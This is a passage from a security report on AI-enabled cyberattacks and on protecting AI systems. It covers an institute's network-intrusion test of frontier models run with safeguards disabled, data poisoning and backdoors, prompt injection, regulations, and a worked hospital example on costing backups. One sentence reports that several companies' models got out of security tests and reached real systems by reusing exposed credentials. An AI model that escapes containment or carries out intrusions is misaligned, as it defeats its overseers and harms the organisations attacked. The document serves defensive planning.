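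### What the December 2026 post adds

On December 1, 2026, four weeks after the annual review, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post by Peter Haigh about a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the details.

The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated office network for a fictional company with valuable research. The network follows many recommended security practices, and the NCSC helped design it. In earlier tests of this kind, the designers planted a series of flaws for the model to find, but this time they planted none. They also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all twelve. The three models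 came out between July and November 2026.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve this network at least three times in four, though they don't guarantee success every time. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of twelve in a row would be $p^{12}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ is under about 78%.

The cost matters as much as the success rate. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At the lower price, a criminal could attack a hundred companies for about $17,000, less than half the median ransom in the Dutch data.

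The network had no security team, cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The institute therefore can't tell whether the models could avoid detection in a live network. The NCSC thinks the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and that attacks like these would probably be detectable, which helps only organisations that monitor their networks.

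In a blog post, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. That phrase isn't on the official probability scale, so it is vaguer than the wording of a formal assessment, though a blog post is quicker to publish.

According to the post, a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. By the institute's figures, open-weight models are four to six months behind the best commercial ones, so the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. Criminals can run such a model on their own machines, where no company can block their requests or close their account. This probably matters more to the insurer than the 2028 date in the annual review.

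### ENISA's ranking for 2030

For its foresight study of threats in 2030, ENISA asked experts to score possible threats by likelihood and impact, then ranked them. Attacks through software dependencies, the outside components that programs are built from, ranked first in both the original 2023 study and its 2024 update. The abuse of AI ranked tenth in the original and ninth in the update.

AI can make most of the other threats on ENISA's list worse, but a ranking of separate threats has no good way to show that. For example, if criminals use an AI agent to slip malicious code into a popular component, the attack belongs under software dependencies, which ranks first. The ranking therefore doesn't mean that ENISA's experts thought AI would matter little.

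Scores of this kind also can't be checked the way "highly likely by 2028" can. The update ranks a shortage of skilled staff second, but a shortage is a condition, not an event, so nobody will be able to determine in 2030 whether it deserved that place. A ranking gives no probabilities, and it doesn't show whether the experts thought the top ten almost equally serious or the first far worse than the rest.

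The 2024 update is still useful as a list of things to consider. It ranks outside components first, which is easy to defend after the last two years, and the insurer's assistant depends on a great many of them. But the update predates agents that can run an intrusion alone, so where it ranks AI abuse shouldn't influence anyone's budget.

### Is AI really behind 84% of ransomware attacks?

In a poll of 1,200 IT and security staff in nine countries by the security company Semperis, 84% of victims had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI, according to the first sentence of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The headline instead presents the 84% as a share of ransomware attacks.

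A share of victims can be much higher than a share of attacks, because one company may suffer several. Suppose each victim had three attacks, and that AI played a part in each with the same independent probability $p$. Then

$$1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.84, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.46.$$

In this example, fewer than half of the attacks would involve AI. If each victim were attacked only once, the two shares would be equal.

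The bigger problem is that victims rarely know whether their attackers used AI. Clark's team needed planted text and hundreds of captured commands to show that an agent had run the JADEPUFFER attacks, and Bitdefender had to study the 3AM commands for signs of a model. Most victims see encrypted files and a ransom note. Some may have inferred AI from a well-written phishing email, which a criminal with good English could also have written. "Exploited" also covers both a chatbot that corrected one email and an agent that carried out the entire attack. The 84% is best read as the share of victims who believe AI played some part.

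In the same survey, 44% of respondents said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI systems. This figure concerns the insurer more directly because it covers attacks on AI, and it is roughly double IBM's 21%. However, the two surveys asked different people about different things, and respondents might have counted an AI server that ransomware encrypted along with everything else. Semperis, like IBM, sells security products.

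An earlier figure of about 80% does not support the 84%. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, attributed about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to criminals who used AI. Security specialists, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper credited almost every well-known ransomware group with using AI and gave no good evidence for it. MIT took the paper off its website late that year. Even if a group has used AI somewhere, counting all its attacks as AI attacks would inflate the result.

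ENISA's 2025 threat landscape contains another 80% figure. According to its executive summary, AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. "Reportedly" means that ENISA was repeating someone else's figure. The source may be KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training and had published a similar figure, 82.6%, for the phishing emails it analysed around that time. If so, a statistic about one company's sample of emails became one about all social engineering, which also includes phone calls and fake job interviews.

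The figure for phishing is more believable than the one for ransomware, because language models are especially good at writing emails and the cost is almost nothing. But neither 80% nor 84% shows whether attacks have become more frequent or more successful, which is what the insurer needs to know. If every phishing gang switched to AI and sent the same number of equally convincing emails, the AI share of phishing would reach 100% with no additional victims.

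### New attacks or old weaknesses?

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. In the speech that Martin previewed, he argued that organisations have tolerated weaknesses for too long, and he blamed decades of "tech on the cheap", such as keeping systems after their makers have stopped supporting them. He argued that AI now lets attackers find and exploit these weaknesses on a scale that used to be impossible, but he doesn't think AI has created new ways to attack.

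The record of recent attacks mostly supports him. Constantin reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's review began in one of four ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote access service. All four are older than modern AI. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that got out of security tests in summer 2026 also reached real systems by basic means in most cases, such as reusing exposed credentials.

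Zero Energy is a problem for the strongest version of Horne's argument. Its designers had followed many good practices, but two models still got in after forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. A company that fixes all its known weaknesses may therefore still have others that only a patient expert would once have found, and that a model can now find for $168. Horne's argument is also about attacks that use AI, rather than attacks on AI systems. Installing an AI assistant makes a company vulnerable to prompt injection, however well it has maintained its older systems.

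So far, attacks haven't increased as fast as the discovery of flaws. Horne pointed out that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. But Martin reported in both September and November that experts had seen no comparable rise in exploitation.

Defenders may be finding the flaws first, since software makers can search their own code and fix it before anyone else looks. Criminals may also have no need for new flaws while stolen passwords still work. More worryingly, the effects may only be delayed. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, so every fix puts those who haven't installed it at greater risk, and investigators may take months to discover the break-ins that follow. The evidence doesn't establish which of these explanations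 is right, and the rise in incidents that Horne predicted is still a forecast.

The NCSC's experts differ somewhat on who will benefit. In the annual review, the agency expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow faster than automated defences. Both views could be right if defenders have an advantage but most are slow to use it. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a company's defensive agent could cause the damage it was meant to prevent by crashing the company's own claims system.

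### What this means for the insurer's assistant

Faster attacks leave less time to install a patch. Suppose that after a flaw in the assistant's serving software becomes public, attackers reach the insurer at random after an average of $T$ days. If the company takes $t$ days to install the fix, the chance that they arrive first is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/T}.$$

With a weekly patching routine ($t = 7$) and an average of ten days, the chance is about 50%. If AI cuts the average to two days, the chance rises to 97%. Patching within twelve hours would then lower it to 22%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the NCSC now wants patches on internet-facing systems within hours. They also show why JADEPUFFER's target, which was more than a year behind on its updates, had very little chance of avoiding compromise.

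The assistant's server also loses any protection it got from being unusual, because an agent like JADEPUFFER's comes with knowledge of such tools. The insurer can avoid much of that risk by taking the server off the public internet, since only its claims handlers need access.

Patching doesn't help against prompt injection. If an attacker's model can write a thousand versions of a claimant's letter and test each one on a similar assistant, a filter that stops 99% of them still lets ten through. More capable attackers therefore strengthen the case for limiting which claims the assistant can open.

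## What do agencies and laws ask of those who run AI systems?

The main European standard on AI security requires limits on what an assistant can open, and American and British agencies give similar advice. Both the standard and the advice are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will make security compulsory for some AI systems, but the EU has postponed that part until December 2027 at the earliest. More general EU laws on network security and data protection already apply to many organisations, whether or not they use AI.

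### The May 2025 guidance on AI data

On May 22, 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends ten practices to organisations that use AI in their daily work. CISA announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

Several of the agencies' recommendations would limit what a thief could obtain or use. They recommend sorting data by sensitivity, encrypting it, restricting access accordingly, and replacing personal details with realistic substitutes before training. They also advise protecting a model's output as strictly as the data that went into it, so the insurer's chat logs would need the same protection as its claims records.

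The agencies recommend protecting training data from poisoning by keeping it in a signed database that accepts new entries but preserves the old ones. If the database fails a certificate check before a training run, the company should stop the run and look for changes. The agencies also want users of foundation models to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This certification covers only known problems, so a developer that had missed a few hundred poisoned pages could still honestly sign it.

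The guidance doesn't cover ransomware or backups, and its measures would help little against a ransomware attack. The insurer could use a hash check to detect changes to its letters but not to restore them. Encrypting the letters wouldn't stop an intruder from encrypting them again.

The insurer shouldn't rely on adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, which NSA and its partners suggest when only a few examples are poisoned. In newer fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues, extra clean data helped little or even brought out the hidden behaviour.

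The agencies write that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from changes in its input, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. This rule also calls for caution, because a model can perform steadily while containing a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

### NIST's unfinished profile

Megas and colleagues' December 2025 draft adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of results that a security programme should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of software. Comments on the draft closed on January 30, 2026. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

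The "SI" in the new name stands for "super intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Documents issued before the order keep their old wording, so anyone looking for the latest US guidance has to search for both terms. The new name doesn't mean that the guidance covers a more powerful kind of system.

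Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each result in the framework, from 1 (the highest) to 3. For securing AI systems, they give priority 1 to an inventory of data that records where it came from, traceable identities for AI systems, and policies that grant each system only the access it needs. They also give priority 1 to mapping network traffic separately for people, ordinary automated programs, AI tools and the outside world. An insurer that knew how much data its assistant normally sends would be more likely to notice someone copying 16 GB of weights.

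In their draft, Megas and colleagues give recovery a lower priority, 3. They advise organisations to write response plans specifically for AI incidents, which include reducing what the model can reach, finding the cause in the logs and restoring a stable backup of the model. They add that restoring the model may also require earlier versions of the dataset. This is sound advice for the insurer whose letters someone altered in March. The low priority may be less alarming than it looks, because the draft assumes that an organisation already has a security programme, and the underlying framework already calls for tested backups.

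### EN 304 223 and the UK code

The European standards organisation ETSI adopted the standard EN 304 223 on December 8, 2025. It grew out of a voluntary UK government code of practice. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Cadzow traces the standard's forerunner, an April 2025 technical specification, to the UK's public consultation on the code. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA.

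National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. For companies, the standard is voluntary unless a contract requires it. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation. Following the standard is therefore unlikely to give a company the legal presumption that its system meets the AI Act, because that presumption comes only from standards the EU has recognised for that purpose.

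The April specification had 13 principles divided into 72 trackable ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also has 13 principles. It uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to comply and "should" for what ETSI recommends. An organisation's duties depend on its role. The insurer fine-tunes a model and then runs it, so it has the duties of both a "developer" and a "system operator".

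As an operator, the insurer would have to give the assistant only the permissions its work requires, and log what the system and its users do. As a developer, it would have to keep the claims letters inside its training and development environments, which would protect them from an intruder who reached only the serving software. To use a poorly documented foundation model, it would have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other protections. For any released model, it would have to repeat the evaluations itself instead of relying on the developer's results.

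ETSI says the insurer "shall" create, test and maintain a recovery plan for its AI system and "shall" adapt its disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. But it says only that the insurer "should" ensure it can restore a known good state, which is what a ransomware victim needs most. ETSI doesn't explain the weaker wording, but the reason may be that a company might have no clean copy to restore after a poisoning attack. Ransomware doesn't create that difficulty, so the insurer would do well to treat this recommendation as a requirement.

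### The AI Act's security rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention ransomware, and it refers to backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust.

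The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of the high-risk rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

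The delay was partly because companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Article 15 sets goals but doesn't explain how to reach them, so without standards a company would have to guess what "appropriate" protection against poisoning means.

Article 15 may never apply to the insurer's assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but probably not answering questions about household policies or drafting letters. If the insurer introduced a model to set health premiums in 2028, that model would have to comply with Article 15.

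The new dates reflect the state of the paperwork rather than when attacks will come. The stronger open-weight models that the NCSC expects in 2027 may arrive before the first postponed duty applies.

### How quickly must an organisation report an attack?

NIS2, an EU directive on network security, covers an estimated 160,000 or more organisations, according to Legiscope's *NIS2 Incident Reporting*. Its Article 21 requires them to manage backups, control access, track their assets and deal with risks from suppliers. These duties cover AI systems along with everything else on the network, although the article doesn't single out AI.

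Article 23 sets three deadlines for reporting a significant incident: an early warning within 24 hours of discovering it, a fuller notification within 72 hours of discovering it, and a final report within a month of that notification. If a cloud company discovers at 10 p.m. on a Friday that ransomware has locked its customers' models, the early warning is due by 10 p.m. on Saturday. A company without weekend staff could easily miss that deadline after a weekend attack like the one on Hugging Face.

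Norppa's *NIS2 incident reporting* explains that an incident is significant if it causes severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. An attack on a supplier can also count if it disrupts the organisation's own service. But a prompt injection that sent out one customer's file would probably fall below the threshold, so even perfect compliance with NIS2 wouldn't produce a full count of attacks on AI systems.

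Insurers report incidents under a separate EU law for the financial sector, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), so NIS2 would affect the insurer mainly through suppliers such as its cloud company. If the stolen data included customers' details, the insurer would normally also have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

One attack can therefore trigger several reporting deadlines. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that the differing deadlines force companies to file premature updates. The complaint has some merit, since the people writing the reports may also be the ones trying to contain the attack. But an early warning helps other organisations only if it arrives while the attackers are still active.

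Reporting incidents in the EU should become somewhat easier. On May 26, 2026, the group that coordinates NIS2 among EU countries adopted common reporting templates, according to *The NIS 2 Directive*, an information website. The European Commission has also proposed a single portal, run by ENISA, for reports under several laws. It was still a proposal in March 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The proposal is part of a wider package than the law that postponed the AI Act's rules. The portal would save companies some paperwork, but it would not change NIS2's deadlines or thresholds, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

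### What evidence lies behind the requirements?

Hash checks on downloaded datasets have the clearest evidence. NSA and its partners cite *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues. Besides the $60 purchase of expired web addresses, the study covered Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone who made false edits just before each page was copied could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The agencies cite no case in which a criminal has carried out such an attack.

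A hash check would stop only the first of these attacks. If an attacker adds false text to Wikipedia before the site copies its pages, the copy already contains that text when somebody calculates the hash, so the file would pass. For that attack, the agencies recommend that Wikipedia copy its pages in random order or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them.

The advice to restore a model from backup rests mostly on expert judgement. Megas and colleagues, the NIST team behind the draft, describe its content as the product of a literature review, advice from experts and public working sessions. Their references for this advice include ENISA's 2025 threat landscape, which ranks ransomware as the most damaging threat, but they also cite that report for hardware inventories and for the use of computer vision to detect intruders in data centres. The reference shows that the team consulted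 the report. The ransomware ranking probably did not shape the draft, though, because the team gave restoring backups only priority 3.

The same is true of ETSI's requirement to limit an assistant's permissions. It cites other organisations' guidance and lists of protective measures, including MITRE ATLAS, the NCSC's 2023 guidelines and frameworks from Cisco and OpenAI, but no set of incident figures. The best evidence for this measure comes from thefts such as the Salesloft Drift case.

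American guidance still relies on similar sources. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents, based on a literature review, conversations with specialists and its own research. NIST is accepting comments until December 18.

Relying on expert judgement is reasonable when good incident data doesn't exist, but agreement between these documents adds limited support because they aren't independent. The NCSC helped write the May 2025 guidance, which cites the NCSC's 2023 guidelines, and EN 304 223 also builds on those guidelines. If the experts behind the 2023 guidelines overlooked something, the later documents could easily repeat the mistake.

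### Shared measures and differences

| | May 2025 guidance | NIST's draft profile | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice | Draft of voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard |
| Inventory | Track the origin and changes of data | Data has priority 1, software 2 and hardware 3 | Required for all assets and the connections between them |
| Access control | Match access to the data's sensitivity | Priority 1, with separate identities for AI systems | Required, with only the permissions the system needs |
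| Provenance | Signed records, with hashes for every dataset | Part of the data inventory | Developers must record public data sources and publish hashes of components they release |
| Backup and recovery | Not covered | Model and dataset versions in response plans, priority 3 | Tested recovery plan required, restoring a good state recommended |
| Supplier checks | Certification from data and model providers | Monitoring suppliers' risks has priority 1 | Required before working with an outside provider |

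The three agree most closely on access control and differ most on recovery. A company that followed only the May 2025 guidance could have excellent records of its training data but no backup. That guidance is stronger than the other two on how to check data, so it works best as a supplement to a general security programme.

They also differ in how easily an outsider could check whether a company had followed them. ETSI has a companion document on assessing systems against EN 304 223, so a customer could ask for an assessment. Asking whether a supplier follows the NSA guidance would tell the customer much less, because the guidance often qualifies its advice with phrases such as "to the extent possible".

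### Do ordinary security controls already cover this?

A security manager might object that most of these measures are ordinary good practice with "AI" added. NIS2 already requires backups, access control and supplier checks for any system. The NIST draft supports this objection. In the part on securing AI systems, Megas and colleagues write "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" for six of the framework's last seven outcomes on suppliers and four of the six on identity and access.

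The documented attacks also support it. For example, ordinary patching would have closed the flaw that JADEPUFFER used. A company with a limited budget would gain more from installing updates and keeping offline backups than from buying a product to detect poisoned models.

Ordinary security practices can miss what is different about AI systems. Megas and colleagues write that these systems are more opaque and harder to predict than other software, and that some weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data. They give AI-specific advice for two of the six outcomes on identity and access. Both are priority 1, while the other four are priority 3. A standard software inventory would list the insurer's serving program but might leave out the 30,000 letters that determine how the model behaves. A standard recovery plan might restore a poisoned copy of the model.

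NIST seems to think that its existing security guidance can apply to AI but needs changes. It is adapting its catalogue of general controls to AI instead of writing a new one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, lists areas for future work, including updating NIST's general incident response guidelines, collecting evidence, and clarifying what developers, operators and users are each responsible for.

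The objection is therefore largely right about ransomware and stolen credentials, where AI mainly adds to what must be protected, but wrong about poisoning, prompt injection and memorised data. An organisation can reasonably start with its existing controls if it extends them to its models and datasets.

### How many organisations comply?

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the postponed duties in Article 15, and organisations that follow voluntary guidance don't have to tell anyone. The nearest evidence is IBM's survey of breached organisations, which found that only 40% had applied access controls to their AI models and data. Since EN 304 223 requires such controls, at most about 40% of those organisations could have met the whole standard. The share was probably much lower, because the standard also requires a tested recovery plan for AI, a full inventory and dozens of other measures.

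IBM's sample may not be typical, and the 40% could be too high, because the answers came from interviews and a company may have controls on paper that its staff routinely bypass. Still, the figure suggests that the insurer shouldn't assume its AI suppliers have even the basic protections common to all of these documents.

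## How does an organisation turn a threat ranking into a plan?

An organisation can build its plan from a list of what it stands to lose, then check the agencies' rankings for threats it has missed. This section uses the example of an invented hospital group with three AI-enabled systems. A fine-tuned triage model suggests how urgently each emergency department patient needs a doctor. A vector index holds guidance for patients, such as when to stop a medicine before an operation. An assistant answers clinicians' questions and can read patient records. The amounts and probabilities are also invented unless a source is given.

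### Assets and threats

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends an inventory of datasets, model files, prompts and the components they depend on, with an owner for each model in use. For the triage model, the inventory would list the weights, the 200,000 old emergency notes it was trained on, the training scripts and the exact version of the foundation model. The scripts are easy to forget, but rebuilding the model costs far more without them.

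The inventory should also record what each system can do. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body, proposes in *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025) placing AI tools on a five-level scale of autonomy and matching human oversight to the level. The triage model would come near the bottom, because a nurse confirms every suggestion. The assistant only reads records, but when the engineers list its permissions, they find that it can open all 400,000 patient records, although a clinician needs only one at a time.

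For each asset, the group then asks what would happen if an outsider read it, altered it or locked it. Four answers seem serious or frequent enough to put a figure on:

| Event | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets patient records through the assistant | 3% | $6,640,000 | $199,200 |
| Someone puts false advice into the guidance index | 2% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
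| Ransomware destroys the triage model and there is no backup | 5% | $380,000 | $19,000 |
| A DDoS attack takes the patient guidance offline for an afternoon | 50% | $5,000 | $2,500 |

The loss for stolen records is a real average that Diaz (2026), in *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*, takes from IBM's latest study, so it has that study's sampling problems. The ransomware loss is $300,000 to rebuild the model, a figure within Clark's range, plus 40 days of extra nursing at $2,000 a day while the engineers rebuild it.

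The probabilities are the least reliable part of the table, so the group should work out how wrong they would have to be to change the ranking. Stolen records stay first unless their true probability is below about 0.6% a year, a fifth of the guess. The order of the next two threats is less certain, because ransomware would overtake false advice if its probability were 11% instead of 5%.

Money is also a poor measure of the harm false advice could do, since a wrong dose might kill someone. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) announces a guide that covers clinical safety only where it overlaps with cybersecurity, so clinicians have to decide what risk to patients is acceptable. They might insist that a pharmacist approve every document in the index, whatever the expected financial loss.

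### What happens if the hospital copies a ranking?

If the group copied ENISA's ranking by number of incidents, DDoS would move from last place to first. The group could then start by spending $12,000 a year on a protection service to prevent an expected loss of $2,500.

ENISA's judgement about impact would suit the group better, but it would still move ransomware from third place to first. The group would buy backups, which it needs, but the assistant could still open every record. The plan would probably leave out false advice in the guidance index, because neither ranking has a category for it.

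ENISA's ranking can still be right for hospitals, because the group's table covers only the three AI-enabled systems. Ransomware that locked the main records system or the laboratories would do far more damage than the loss of a triage model. The group should keep ransomware at the top of its general security plan and use its own table to decide what else the AI systems need.

A list of protective measures is safer to copy than a list of threats, because one measure often helps against several threats. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, describes voluntary goals for health organisations with limited resources. The goals prioritise multi-factor authentication (a second login step), an asset inventory, prompt patching and planning for incidents. Each would help this group. But a second login step wouldn't stop a prompt injection,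 because the assistant has already logged in when it reads the malicious text. Patching the assistant also wouldn't stop it from opening 400,000 records.

### How much work can the hospital afford to lose?

The recovery point is the maximum amount of work, measured in time, that an organisation accepts losing in an attack. A recovery point of seven days means that the latest usable copy must never be more than a week old.

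Suppose engineers are still improving the triage model and each day's work is worth $4,000. An attack is equally likely at any moment between two backups, so on average it destroys half the work done between them. The average loss is 3.5 days' work, or $14,000, with weekly backups and 14 days' work, or $56,000, with four-weekly backups. With no backup, the group pays the full $300,000 to rebuild.

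At a 5% chance of attack per year, weekly backups therefore save

$$0.05 \times (\$300{,}000 - \$14{,}000) = \$14{,}300 \text{ a year}.$$

The same sum for other probabilities and schedules gives these yearly savings compared with having no backup:

| Chance of attack per year | Four-weekly backups | Weekly backups | Daily backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,440 | $2,860 | $2,980 |
| 5% | $12,200 | $14,300 | $14,900 |
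| 10% | $24,400 | $28,600 | $29,800 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from having any usable backup. At 5%, going from four-weekly to weekly backups saves another $2,100 a year, and going from weekly to daily saves only $600 more.

No agency publishes the probability of such an attack on an AI system, so the hospital can't look up which row applies to it. It can, however, work out the lowest probability at which backups are worth paying for. If weekly backups cost $2,000 a year, they break even at

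$$\frac{\$2{,}000}{\$286{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

Deciding whether the risk is above 0.7% is much easier than deciding whether it is 3% or 8%. A group whose model shares storage and accounts with its ordinary systems would find it hard to argue that its risk is below 0.7%.

These averages are useful for a budget but not for setting the recovery point, which is about the worst case. An attack just before the next weekly backup would destroy seven days' work, worth $28,000. If the group can't accept that, it needs more frequent backups even though the average saving is small.

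The three systems also need different recovery points. Once the engineers stop changing the triage model, one good copy is enough until the next training run. The guidance index may need a daily copy, because losing yesterday's correction to a dose is worse than losing a day of engineering work. The group could save the assistant's system prompt and permissions after each change, since the files are tiny.

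### How long can it manage without them?

The recovery time is the longest outage an organisation accepts. The group chooses two days for the triage model. Nurses can sort patients without the model, at an extra cost of $2,000 a day, but by the third day they would be slower and more tired.

The engineers then estimate what a restore involves. They allow 12 hours to set up a clean server, six to replace every access key the intruder might have seen, eight to test the model and four for a senior clinician to approve it. The total is 30 hours, within the two-day limit. Copying the weights takes minutes, so faster storage would hardly help. Rebuilding without a backup would take 40 days, so backups also avoid up to 38 days of extra nursing, worth

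$$0.05 \times 38 \times \$2{,}000 = \$3{,}800 \text{ a year}.$$

The assistant can wait longer, because clinicians can open the records themselves. It also can't come back before the records system does. If the group has to rebuild the guidance index instead of restoring a copy, it will need the underlying documents first, as Clark notes. The plan should therefore give the order in which systems return, and the AI systems will often be near the end.

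For some services, the harm from an outage has little to do with staffing. Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* mentions a 2024 ransomware attack on a London blood-testing provider that severely disrupted care and contributed to at least one death. If the group's doctors come to depend on the triage model to spot sepsis, two days without it may be too long. According to the same article, the NCSC advises storing response plans offline and preparing to keep records by hand. A folder in each emergency department with a paper triage form and a list of phone numbers would cost almost nothing, and it could also hold the legal reporting deadlines.

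### Copies that ransomware can't reach

All these savings assume that the backup survives the attack. If the attacker also destroys the backup with probability $r$, the saving from weekly backups falls to

$$0.05 \times (1-r) \times \$286{,}000.$$

If $r$ is one half, the group saves $7,150 a year instead of $14,300. If the only backup is on the same storage as the model, $r$ is close to one and the backup gives almost no protection against ransomware.

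In *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 NCSC article, James L writes that the agency had seen many incidents in which ransomware encrypted connected USB drives and network storage that held backups, and that ransomware had also reached connected cloud storage. He recommends that at least one backup be offline at any given time. He points out that a company can follow the popular 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies on two devices with one off-site, without having any copy offline.

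The group can't unplug cloud storage, but it can get close to the same effect. It could let its backup program add new copies but never change or delete old ones, and refuse all connections outside a short daily window. An intruder who took over the program could then fill the storage with useless data but not alter or delete last week's copy.

The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* covers less obvious ways to lose a backup. If the service keeps only the last ten copies, an attacker can make ten corrupted ones in an hour and displace all the good ones. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping copies for a fixed time instead of a fixed number. An attacker can also delete the key that decrypts the backup, or close every account that can open it. The agency suggests keeping the main key on paper in a safe, and agreeing with the provider on a way to reach the backup when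 the hospital's own systems are down.

Its example storage policy is to keep daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year. For a 16 GB triage model, that is about 42 copies, or 672 GB, which would fit on an ordinary external drive. The patient records and scans would need far more space, so storage cost is not a good reason to leave the model out of the backups.

### Theft, poisoning and the choice of controls

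Backups can't undo the theft of patient records, and the average loss from a breach, as reported by IBM, is about 22 times the cost of rebuilding the model.

The natural control is to let the assistant open only the record of the patient the clinician is treating. Suppose this costs $30,000 a year in engineers' time and cuts the loss from a breach by nine tenths. The expected saving is 0.03 × 0.9 × $6,640,000, or about $179,000 a year. That estimate is probably too high, because some costs, such as fees for investigators and lawyers, don't shrink with the number of records. If the loss fell by only half, the saving would still be almost $100,000 a year.

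Monthly copies kept for a year give the group a better chance of having a clean version after poisoning than the insurer's 90 days of backups, but the group still needs provenance records to tell which copy is clean. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks for "secure, verifiable model backups", and verifying them is the harder part. Preventing false advice in the first place is likely to be cheaper. If having a pharmacist approve and digitally sign each guidance document lowers the yearly chance from 2% to 0.5%, it saves an expected $30,000 a year (0.015 × $2,000,000).

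The group can now compare the controls:

| Control | Saving per year | Cost per year | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly offline backups of the triage model | $18,100 | $2,000 | $9.05 |
| Limiting the assistant to one patient's record | $179,280 | $30,000 | $5.98 |
| A pharmacist's signature on all guidance | $30,000 | $10,000 | $3.00 |
| DDoS protection | At most $2,500 | $12,000 | At most $0.21 |

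Backups are so cheap that they come first here, although ransomware ranked only third among the threats. Even a perfect ranking of threats therefore doesn't determine what to buy first. With $42,000, the group would buy the first three measures. With $32,000, it could buy only the first two, although the clinicians might object that patients' safety shouldn't depend on a $10,000 difference in the budget.

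The savings can't just be added together, because one double-extortion attack could both destroy the model and expose records. The table also treats one large loss the same as many small ones with the same total. A hospital group that couldn't survive a $6.64 million loss should spend more on preventing it than this arithmetic would justify.

### Rehearsing a restore

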